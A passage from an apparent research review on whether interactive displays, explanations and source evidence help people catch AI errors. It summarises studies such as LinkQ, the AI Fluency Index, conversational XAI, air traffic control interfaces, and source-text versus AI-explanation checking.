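| Arbitrary grouping | Weekly working hours in bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |

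The 11 data scientists had 44 chances to identify these faults and succeeded 11 times. They did much better on a question that didn't require reading a chart closely. Ten of them saw the problem with applying a model trained on 1994 data to the present.

Kaur and colleagues, who also surveyed 197 data scientists, found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even after a tutorial. People trusted the tools partly because the tools produced charts and were publicly available. Participants leaned towards putting the model into use even when they had noticed something suspicious about it or the researchers had shown them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

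All 11 had a tool, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more faults or fewer without one. The four who noticed the spike at age 38 may well have needed the chart to see it. Kaur and colleagues do cite an experiment by other researchers in which too much information about a model's workings led people to follow it when it was wrong, apparently by overwhelming them. Kaur (2024) notes that interpretability tools have since gained interactive features for exploring the data and the model, and repeating the experiment with those would be useful.

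### Believing a wrong answer because the query looks right

LinkQ, a system that uses a language model to query databases, is a harder test of the critics' view because its designers wanted users to catch the model's errors. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built for knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. The user asks a question in ordinary English, the model turns it into a formal query, and the database returns the result. LinkQ answered 54% to 92% of test questions correctly, depending on the kind of question.

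Five visual aids help users judge the answer:

- A state diagram highlights the stage that LinkQ has reached, such as searching the database or writing the query.
- An editor displays the query, with the model's explanation of it.
- A table lists the things and relations that the query refers to, with a description of each.
- A query graph draws the structure of the query.
- A results graph shows how the results connect.

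Caution icons mark the places where the model wrote the text and might have made something up.

The 14 participants were practitioners who had worked with both knowledge graphs and language models. Li and colleagues told them at the start that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, and demonstrated this with a question about Harry Potter. The tasks included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

All 14 participants worked in AI or data science with a focus on cybersecurity, but they often believed LinkQ's wrong answers, and some invented reasons for them. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the best-picture winner for 2023, one person remembered that the film was old but wondered whether the sequel had won. When LinkQ wrongly found no security vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another thought this made sense because Chrome probably has a lot of support.

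Participants who knew knowledge graphs well inspected the query and spent longer on it than the others. If its structure matched the query they had in mind, they generally believed the answer, including some wrong answers. Before running the query, one was certain that the answer would be correct. Participants with little experience almost never looked at the query before running it.

Li and colleagues think the state diagram, which was the participants' favourite, probably contributed most to this overconfidence. This is plausible because the diagram highlights "searching" whether the search finds the right film or the wrong one, so it shows users how LinkQ works but not whether its answer is correct. The query graph is more informative, but a query can have the right structure and still refer to the wrong film.

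Seven of the 14 participants did better than this, following links to the underlying entries. One used them to confirm that Novak Djokovic had won Wimbledon in 2019 and then to find his birthplace. Five participants checked an answer against related facts in the database, and four accepted answers without trying to check them. Participants also said they were less confident when they couldn't follow a link to a source, which is a sensible reason for doubt.

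The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the visual aids raised anyone's trust. A person who made excuses for *Gladiator* in LinkQ might have made the same excuses for a sentence in a chat window. Li and colleagues infer the cause from what participants said as they worked, and they don't report how many wrong answers people accepted or how confident people were when they missed an error. That confidence is the most important measurement when people review the work of AI agents. Three of the 14 participants had also helped with LinkQ's early design. The study does show that five visual aids, a demonstration and on-screen warnings did not stop knowledgeable people from believing wrong answers.

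### Fewer questions about finished-looking work

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) provides much broader but shallower evidence. Anthropic used an automated tool to look for signs of skilled AI use in 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude made an artifact, such as a program, a document or an interactive tool.

Users gave more direction in those conversations. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and give examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

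Conversations in which users refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely as others to include questions about its reasoning. Users refined artifacts more often than other output, by 9.7 points, so one would expect them to have questioned Claude more, which makes the drop more striking.

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished if it looks finished, but offers two other explanations. People may ask for artifacts when facts matter less, such as when designing the look of an app. Or they may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. This is a serious possibility for programs, because running one is often a better test than asking Claude to justify it.

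The figures are correlations, and they combine interactive tools with code and ordinary documents. They don't measure whether Claude's work was correct, so they can't show whether fewer questions meant more missed errors. The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out anyone who took Claude's first reply and left.

For *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), Lee, Ward and colleagues asked 20 people with no training in data visualization to make charts with ChatGPT. Each person did three tasks with data on films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. The 178 charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each, most often missing units, and 22 were unusable. Participants still rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Eight linked their trust to how clear the charts looked. One, whose charts averaged 2.4 flaws, described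 a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand."

In 60 sessions, people tried only three times to verify the data or method behind a chart. Even the eight participants who expressed some distrust of ChatGPT rarely checked its work. People mostly reacted when something looked wrong, but many errors aren't visible in the chart. Two participants received nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time. Either chart would look fine by itself, but the trends ran in opposite directions because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one and added them up in the other.

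Participants still made few factual errors. They wrote down three to five findings per session, and only 11 in the whole study, or about 4% to 6%, were wrong. Ten of the 11 came from badly designed charts. This count probably misses some harm, because a person can read a chart of totals correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if averages would have suited the question better. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare polished charts with plain ones, so the evidence linking clarity to trust comes from what people said in interviews.

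ChatGPT's charts were static, but when Lee and colleagues gave Claude the same 60 opening requests, it built interactive dashboards with tabs, filters and pop-up labels. Claude's charts had fewer flaws on average (1.05 against 2.47), but the dashboards failed in new ways. Some charts came out empty, and for one of them, Claude still described a strong downward slope between engine power and fuel economy. A user would probably notice an empty chart. Claude also often dropped data without saying so, which would be much harder to notice because a filter can only sort through the data that remain. The researchers found these faults by examining the dashboards themselves, and no one has tested whether novices using the filters would have found them too.

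## Does interactivity add anything to a good static display?

Claude's dashboards had filters and ChatGPT's charts did not, but their content also differed, so comparing them reveals little about what filters do. Most research on interactive displays has the same problem, including the mathematics experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

A fair test compares an interactive display with a static one that has the same content. This is relatively easy when users can only open, hide or sort existing content, because a static page can show it all at once. It is harder when users can ask the AI new questions, because a static page can include answers only to questions its designer thought of. For instance, a user might change a loan applicant's income to see whether the decision changes.

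### Adding controls to the same picture

Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021) made the cleanest comparison, though it didn't involve AI. In *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, they added ways to interact with a static visualization, and participants used it to solve problems that require combining new evidence with a base rate, which people find hard. To illustrate, suppose that 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong, and a checking tool flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. In every 100 outputs, the tool flags 4 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones, so only about 30% of flagged outputs are wrong, though many people would guess that a flagged output is probably wrong.

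In two online studies, adding interaction did not make people more accurate and sometimes made them significantly less accurate. The effect depended on the underlying picture and on people's spatial ability.

*Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop, includes an experiment in which some operators could choose which information to see. They worked faster and trusted the system more than those who couldn't. Their performance was 55%, against 51% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The control may have improved decisions a little, but the evidence that it raised trust is much stronger.

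### Letting people question the AI

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether people notice more of an AI's mistakes when they can experiment with it. The study recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. In one, people predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

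For each task, Liu and colleagues used a simple statistical model as the AI, trained only on defendants older than about 25 or only on longer biographies. Each participant judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it, with younger defendants or shorter biographies. AI systems often do worse on unfamiliar cases, so people might have more to contribute there.

| Task | Cases | People alone | AI alone |
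|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Like the training data | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial violation | Unlike it | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Like the training data | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | Unlike it | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | Like the training data | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession | Unlike it | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The static explanation gave the AI's prediction and used colour to show which details of the case counted for or against it. The interactive explanation also let people change a defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Only the interactive version listed the weight of each detail as a number, so even here the content was not quite the same.

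Participants practised on a few examples before judging the 20 cases. Five groups had static or interactive explanations during practice, judging or both, and a sixth had no help.

Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any task, on either kind of case, and they did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group with interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often of the six groups on both kinds of case, though not significantly more often than the group with static explanations throughout. When the defendants were like those in the training data, the interactive group agreed with the AI significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

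In both defendant tasks, people with interactive explanations throughout were nevertheless more likely to find the AI's help useful than people with static ones. People with interactive explanations also spent longer on the study, typically about 12 minutes compared with 7 for those without.

In a survey at the end, people who had used the controls in the pretrial task were more likely to say that a defendant's age or type of offence had influenced them, and less likely to mention prior convictions, one of the best predictors. In the reoffending task, those who had used the controls mentioned race and sex more often, although race was among the strongest predictors in that data. Liu and colleagues suspect that experimenting with the AI reinforced people's existing biases, but they present this as preliminary.

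In an earlier pilot with 15 people at a university, some participants ignored the controls and others played with them too much. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

The defendant tasks were a hard test for any display. Users can change a defendant's age to see how the AI uses it, but nothing on the screen can tell them whether this defendant will miss a court date. Interactive explanations might help more when people can see a mistake by looking in the right place. The participants were online workers, and judges might have used the controls differently.

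*Selective Explanations* (2023) also reports that people who gave input to shape the AI's explanations found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better. Their accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly from those of people without these explanations, though both results were close to the usual threshold (p = 0.09 and p = 0.06).

### Dashboards and conversations

People who don't know what to do with a slider might do better if they could ask questions in words. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) notes that static dashboards often don't support this kind of exchange and describes conversation as a more interactive alternative.

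*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two approaches with 306 people. Each person judged ten loan applications, first alone and then again after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the verdict. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, including the smallest change to the application that would reverse the verdict.

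Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation, each through a different chatbot. Two of the chatbots used menus, and one of these prompted people to test the reasons behind their first decision. The third used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and let people type any question.

| Interface | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the right answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy | Minutes |
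|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Menu chatbot with prompts | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

The percentages for keeping a right answer are similar to a hit rate, but they cover only the AI errors that people had avoided on their own. People who used the dashboard gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one far more often than people who saw only the verdict. They also seemed to accept good advice more often, so final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group would have been more accurate on average if its members had accepted every verdict.

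The dashboard and the menu chatbots therefore seem mostly to have changed response bias, by making people readier to accept whatever the AI said. The GPT-4 chatbot looks worse, because its users gave in to wrong advice significantly more often than dashboard users but were no more likely to accept good advice. They were also the worst at identifying which details of an application had mattered most to the AI. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, but they did not test for it directly.

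No group saw the same explanations in static form, so the explanations themselves, rather than the interactivity, may have caused the extra overreliance. Still, half an hour or more with an interactive display did not protect people in the experiment from bad advice. The GPT-4 result suggests that a more fluent interface can increase overreliance.

### Understanding the AI without noticing its mistakes

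Interactivity can teach people how an algorithm behaves, although *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports mixed findings. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the better results. The researchers gave 199 online workers an algorithm that sorted master's applicants into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

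The interactive versions let people change an applicant's test scores and other details and watch the decision update, while the static versions let them browse a fixed set of applicants. One version of each kind also had a chart showing how the algorithm added up the details to reach its decision. A control group saw only a list of what the algorithm considered. Everyone then answered 12 quiz questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more.

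The regression results in the paper imply these averages:

| Version | Quiz score (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

People with an interactive version answered 1.5 to 1.8 more questions correctly than people with the matching static version. Cheng and colleagues put the difference at about two questions, but they appear to have counted the control group as static. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People with an interactive version rated their understanding somewhat higher and understood the algorithm better, so this is not false confidence. They also spent over four minutes longer, which may account for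 some of the improvement.

But the quiz tested whether people could predict the algorithm's decisions, not whether they could tell if those decisions were right. Someone could learn to predict every rejection without considering whether the applicants deserved it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the weights that the model gave to features such as floor area. None of the displays was interactive, so the experiments test the effect of adding information to a static display.

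In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of a model with only two features were best at guessing its predictions. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, the same amount it added for 350 square feet, and didn't account for how unusual the combination was. People who saw the weights could have spotted this flaw, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see them.

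The second experiment gave the same result with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth tested whether the weights had distracted people from the apartment's details. The difference returned, except among people who saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the idea that people had missed the extra bathrooms because they were focused on the model's numbers.

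The weights were still useful for finding flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used them to work out which apartments would fool the model. They suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, much as some mammography software shows its marks only on request. They did not test this, but it is a good argument for interactivity, because a static display must either omit details or crowd the screen, while an interactive one can show them when the user wants them.

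### Finding patterns by chance

Users who choose what to look at are also much more likely to mistake chance variation for a real effect than users who see a single fixed picture. Suppose an AI correctly reports that a price rise had no effect on a shop's sales. The manager checks this by filtering sales by region, age group, product and day of the week. Sales vary by chance in every view, and some of this variation will look like an effect of the price rise.

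If each view has a 5% chance of showing a random change large enough to look real, the manager who checks 20 independent views has a 64% chance of finding at least one false pattern (1 − 0.95^20). A dashboard with three filters and four settings for each has 64 combinations, and checking all of them would raise the chance to 96%. Views of the same data usually overlap, so the true figures would differ somewhat, but the risk still grows with the number of views.

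Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues give an example from their own survey, in which people who went to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. Koonchanok et al. (2023) warn that tools designed for quick exploration could lead people to treat such noise as insight.

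In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had people explore artificial datasets with a visualization tool. The researchers had made the data, so they knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the insights people reported were false.

That 60% is the share of reported patterns that were false, whereas the 64% in the shop example is the chance of finding at least one false pattern. The share also depends on how many real patterns there are to find. If 10 of 100 views contain a real pattern, a user might notice 8 of those and mistake noise for a pattern in 5% of the other 90 views. About 36% of their findings would then be false. A higher share suggests that real patterns were rarer or that people mistook noise for patterns more often.

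The task probably matters too. The participants who reached 60% had been asked for any reliable observations. *Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with another study, in which people used an exploration tool for specific tasks and about 20% of the answers were false. Someone checking a particular AI claim may therefore do better than someone browsing for anything interesting.

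None of these studies had people check an AI's work, but chance patterns could mislead a reviewer. The shop manager might reject a correct report because sales happened to fall among customers over 60 on Tuesdays. Or, if the report were wrong, the manager might keep filtering until one view supported it by chance, then accept it with more confidence than before.

A common remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of views grows. With 20 views, the manager could use a threshold of 0.25% for each, which brings the chance of any false pattern back to about 5%. However, this makes real patterns harder to detect. The manager also has to count every view, including those that showed nothing interesting, which few people would remember to do. A dashboard could keep count automatically. Zgraggen and colleagues found that a method that took every comparison into account worked about as well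 as checking each insight against a second dataset. Sarma and colleagues found that showing people how uncertain the data were could also reduce false discoveries.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could isolate the effect of interactivity by letting one group explore a display and giving each person in a second group a static page with the same views that one of the explorers had opened. Comparing the two groups' hit rates, false alarm rates and confidence would show whether operating the display improves checking or only creates false confidence. Yeh and Wickens used a similar design, in which half of the participants watched a route that someone else had steered.

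A third group should get the best static page a skilled designer can make, because an explorer may choose poor views. A company deciding whether to pay for an interactive dashboard also needs to know whether it beats a good report.

The experiment should use errors the AI actually made, at about the rate they occur in practice, and its reviewers should be people who do this kind of review for a living. It would need many reviewers because each would see few errors. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong and each person reviews 40, so a typical reviewer sees two errors. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 70% would take about 350 verdicts on wrong outputs in each group, or at least 175 reviewers per group. It would take more if some reviewers are much more careful than others.

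## Does the display show independent evidence or only the machine's own account?

A third view of interactive displays holds that a display helps people catch errors when it shows them independent evidence, and that its buttons and polish matter much less. Independent evidence is information that the AI did not produce and that could show its output to be wrong, such as raw data or a source text. If everything on the display came from the AI, someone can filter, replay and question it for an hour without finding out whether the AI is right.

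### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions about an AI's advice only if it helps them verify that the advice is correct. Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through. A person who gets only this answer must solve the maze alone, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a route.

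Many problems in computer science have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding such a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once.

In the maze example, the AI drew the route but not the walls, so a person can follow the route and check it against the walls, which are independent evidence. But if the route crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way through, and if the AI reports that there is no way through, the person has no route to check.

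Whether people can verify an answer depends on the question as well as the explanation. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, so the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. Those words are in the review, but the reader can't tell from them that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

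Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments on AI advice, including the studies of defendants and apartment prices. For each, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not allow verification and the combination did no better. In three more, the combination did better, even when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. In the other five, the explanation allowed verification and the combination did better.

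This perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. Many of the failures also come from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where no information available at the time could settle the answer. Those failures show that explanations don't help much when people can't verify the answer, but they don't show how much verification would have helped.

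An explanation can also expose a mistake without revealing the right answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps in practice, because an AI often makes a mistake for a plausible reason, as with the film review. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, which can lead a reviewer to reject a correct answer.

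Many researchers want explanations to describe faithfully how an AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, this matters less than whether the explanation helps people check the answer. The apartment model's weights, for example, faithfully described how it set prices, but seeing them made people worse at correcting an inflated price.

### Comparing two sources on one screen

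In one air traffic control study, the advice and the independent evidence shared a screen. Controllers must keep aircraft at the same height at least five nautical miles apart. They watch the aircraft on radar, and future systems may also advise them on where to turn an aircraft or how fast to fly it. In *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) tested whether an ecological interface, which shows the constraints of a task, helps people notice when such advice is based on bad data.

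Their interface was the solution space diagram, a ring that appears around an aircraft when the controller selects it. Each point in the ring stands for a speed and heading the aircraft could take, and an arrow marks its current ones. Every nearby aircraft rules out a triangle of points that would bring the two aircraft too close. Each triangle points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, and is wider when that aircraft is closer. If the arrow's tip is inside a triangle, the controller can resolve the conflict by dragging the tip to a clear area.

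Radar supplied the positions on the screen, but the diagram used positions that the aircraft broadcast. In some of the test scenarios, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, the largest difference that field studies have found. This put its triangle in the wrong place, so a gap could look safe even though using it would bring two aircraft too close together. To find the fault, a participant had to match the triangles to the aircraft on the radar and notice that one didn't line up.

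Half of the 16 participants had links that made this easier. Clicking a triangle highlighted its aircraft on the radar, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The other half had the same diagram without the links, so the experiment also isolates the effect of an interactive feature better than most.

The participants were aerospace engineering students and staff at Delft University of Technology. None was a professional controller, but they all already knew the diagram and completed ten training runs. The researchers warned them that position errors could occur. Each participant worked through four test scenarios with about 11 aircraft on the screen. In each scenario, the system gave four pieces of advice, and participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one before the system carried it out. In two of the scenarios, the position error made three of the four pieces of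 advice wrong.

To diagnose the fault, a participant had to identify the aircraft and explain the error aloud. People with the links did this significantly more often than people without them in complex traffic (p = 0.046), but not in simple traffic. They also rejected more of the bad advice, but the difference was not significant, and both groups accepted a lot of the bad advice.

However, accepting advice was a poor measure of believing it. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the system had given advice about it, so many pressed a button to gain control and then steered their own way. The "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which may have made people more likely to press it. Some participants also wrongly thought the fault made the advice inefficient but still safe, so they accepted the advice and then adjusted the course.

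The quickest way to use the links was to click the triangles near the suggested course, then point at the aircraft that remained. The researchers did not teach this method, and only three of the eight people with links found it. Two of those three rejected most of the faulty advice. This suggests that people need training to benefit from the links. However, one person without links did about as well, and careful people may be more likely to find a good method.

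With eight people in each group and many comparisons, a p-value of 0.046 is only weak evidence. When there was a fault in simple traffic, people with the links opened more diagrams and took longer to respond than people without them, although the researchers had predicted that the links would make checking quicker.

### When the display calculates the evidence

The radar could expose the fault because it measured positions separately. An ecological display often has to calculate quantities that no sensor measures, which can remove the independent check. In the earlier water tank example, 10 litres a minute flow in and 6 flow out, but the tank gains only 1. Without a meter on the outflow, the display might calculate it as 10 minus 1, or 9 litres a minute. The water balance would then always add up, and the display would show a leak as heavy use.

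Borst and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment on this kind of problem, in which Reising and Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They tested each with ample sensors and with barely enough. People diagnosed failures best using the ecological display with ample sensors. With barely enough sensors, their performance fell much more on the ecological display than on the conventional diagram. It was then slightly worse on the ecological display, but the difference was not significant.

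The likely reason appears in an earlier doctoral thesis by Reising (1999), *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, which used a simulated pasteurization plant. Information about the plant's higher-level functions seemed to help people diagnose faults when it came from dedicated sensors. When the display derived it from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant, it still helped people detect faults, but they identified the causes less accurately.

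Inaccurate sensors may do less harm than missing ones. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in the sensors of another simulated plant. People with an ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people with a different display at every level of noise. But this result concerns only speed, and someone could reach a target quickly without noticing that a reading was wrong.

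### Source text or an AI's explanation

When people check a language model's work, the independent evidence is often a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The AI, a small open model from OpenAI, had answered every question correctly, so the researchers also asked it for plausible wrong answers, and on average 30% of the answers people checked were wrong. For example, it moved a Scottish study to Alberta and replaced camera traps with drones.

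One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword search ranked as the best matches for the answer. The third saw an explanation written by an AI. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer, but they had actually asked the same model that wrote the answer to justify it.

The paper reports accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Together, these give rough estimates of the hit rate, the false alarm rate and d′:

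| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Verdicts correct | Seconds per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with the AI explanation were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the other groups. In a set of 100 answers, they would catch about 12 of the 30 wrong ones, compared with 24 for people with passages and 22 for people with the full article. They would reject only one right answer, compared with 11 for the passage group and 6 for the article group.

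The similar d′ values suggest that the explanation mostly changed response bias, so telling people to be stricter might recover some of the missed errors. But the estimates are too rough to rule out a loss of sensitivity, especially because the false alarm rate was only 2%.

People who saw the explanation were as confident in their verdicts as the others (4.2 out of 5), though they missed more than twice as many errors. They also rated their trust in the AI that gave the answers higher, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who saw the full article and 4.3 for those who saw passages. They did not trust the explanation itself more than the others trusted the article or passages. This makes the effect harder to guard against, because a warning to distrust explanations would not address people's trust in the answers.

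Passages saved time, but the search used the AI's answer to choose them, so they could leave out a part of the article that contradicted the answer. On answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. People with passages fell in between, though their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people with the full article. Irons and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

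The explanation group had no access to the article, whereas many AI tools provide both explanations and links. The researchers also asked the model to justify each answer, which made its explanations more one-sided than a genuine check would be. However, the model sometimes explained that a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in. People might have caught even fewer errors if every explanation had supported the model's answer.

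In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. The sources seem to have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a general shift towards acceptance or suspicion can't produce both changes.

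People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. So an AI's own account can help reveal an error, but only if it contains a contradiction and the reader notices.

### Arguments without evidence

Sometimes a reviewer has nothing outside the AI's output to check against, or lacks the knowledge to use it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set up this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of which the participants couldn't solve. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

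There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model had generated before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what many chatbots show. The other two saw explanations that a model had written afterwards, either defending the answer or giving arguments both for and against it. The last column here is an estimate from the paper's acceptance rates:

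| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers with a trace as with no explanation, and many more right answers. Measured by d′, the trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones at least as well as arguments for and against did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that traces increased false trust and that arguments for and against were the only format that helped.

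The two-sided group accepted wrong answers least often, which is an advantage when missed errors do serious harm. But each group gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so chance could easily explain the 7-point difference from the answer-only group. The format is worth testing again in a larger experiment because it at least suggests where an error might be.

No format helped much. People judged between 54% and 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Fok and Weld would predict this, because these participants could read the arguments but usually couldn't check them.

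Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation had helped. They found the argument for the answer helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other format, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, yet they were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7%). A trace that seems easy to follow may persuade people that the answer is right, but the traces they found unhelpful may instead have belonged to answers that were easier to judge.

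### Displays built by the AI that gave the answer

In *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that agents that write and run programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, can already draw charts without a charting library. They also warn that most visualization systems expect a single table, though the data often come from several, and that hiding how the tables were combined can introduce subtle errors. This problem also affects charts made by people.

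A join combines tables by matching their rows. Suppose a shop has 1,000 orders of $100 each, so its sales are $100,000. Customers paid for 300 of the orders in two instalments, and a separate table lists every payment. An AI joins the orders table to the payments table to show sales by payment method. Each order with two payments then appears twice, with its full price in both rows. If the AI adds up the prices, the dashboard will show sales of $130,000.

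The rest of the dashboard can work correctly. The manager can filter by region and find that the regional figures add up to $130,000, because the page calculates them and the total from the same faulty table. They would add up whether or not the total was right, so the match is no evidence that it is, as with the calculated outflow in the water tank. But a manager who has tried every filter may feel that they have tested the figure thoroughly.

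Showing the original records would help. If clicking a bar opened the list of orders behind it, the manager might notice the same order number twice. Comparing the chart with the total in the shop's accounts would reveal the error even faster. Participants in the LinkQ study who followed links to the underlying database entries were also checking the original records.

Omissions are harder to find this way. If the AI also joins the orders to an outdated customer list and keeps only the rows that match, orders from new customers will disappear. No filter can reveal them, as with the data that Claude's dashboards dropped. The manager needs a count of the original orders or a figure from another source.

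Evidence also has to be quick enough to check. Fekete and colleagues give the example of an AI that labels the contents of a video archive and mistakes motorcycles for bicycles. Nobody can watch every clip, but a thumbnail beside each label would let people spot the mistake at a glance. The thumbnail works because it comes from the video, not from the AI's description. A green tick labelled "totals verified" would be even quicker to read, but if the AI ran that test on its own joined table, the tick would appear beside $130,000 too.

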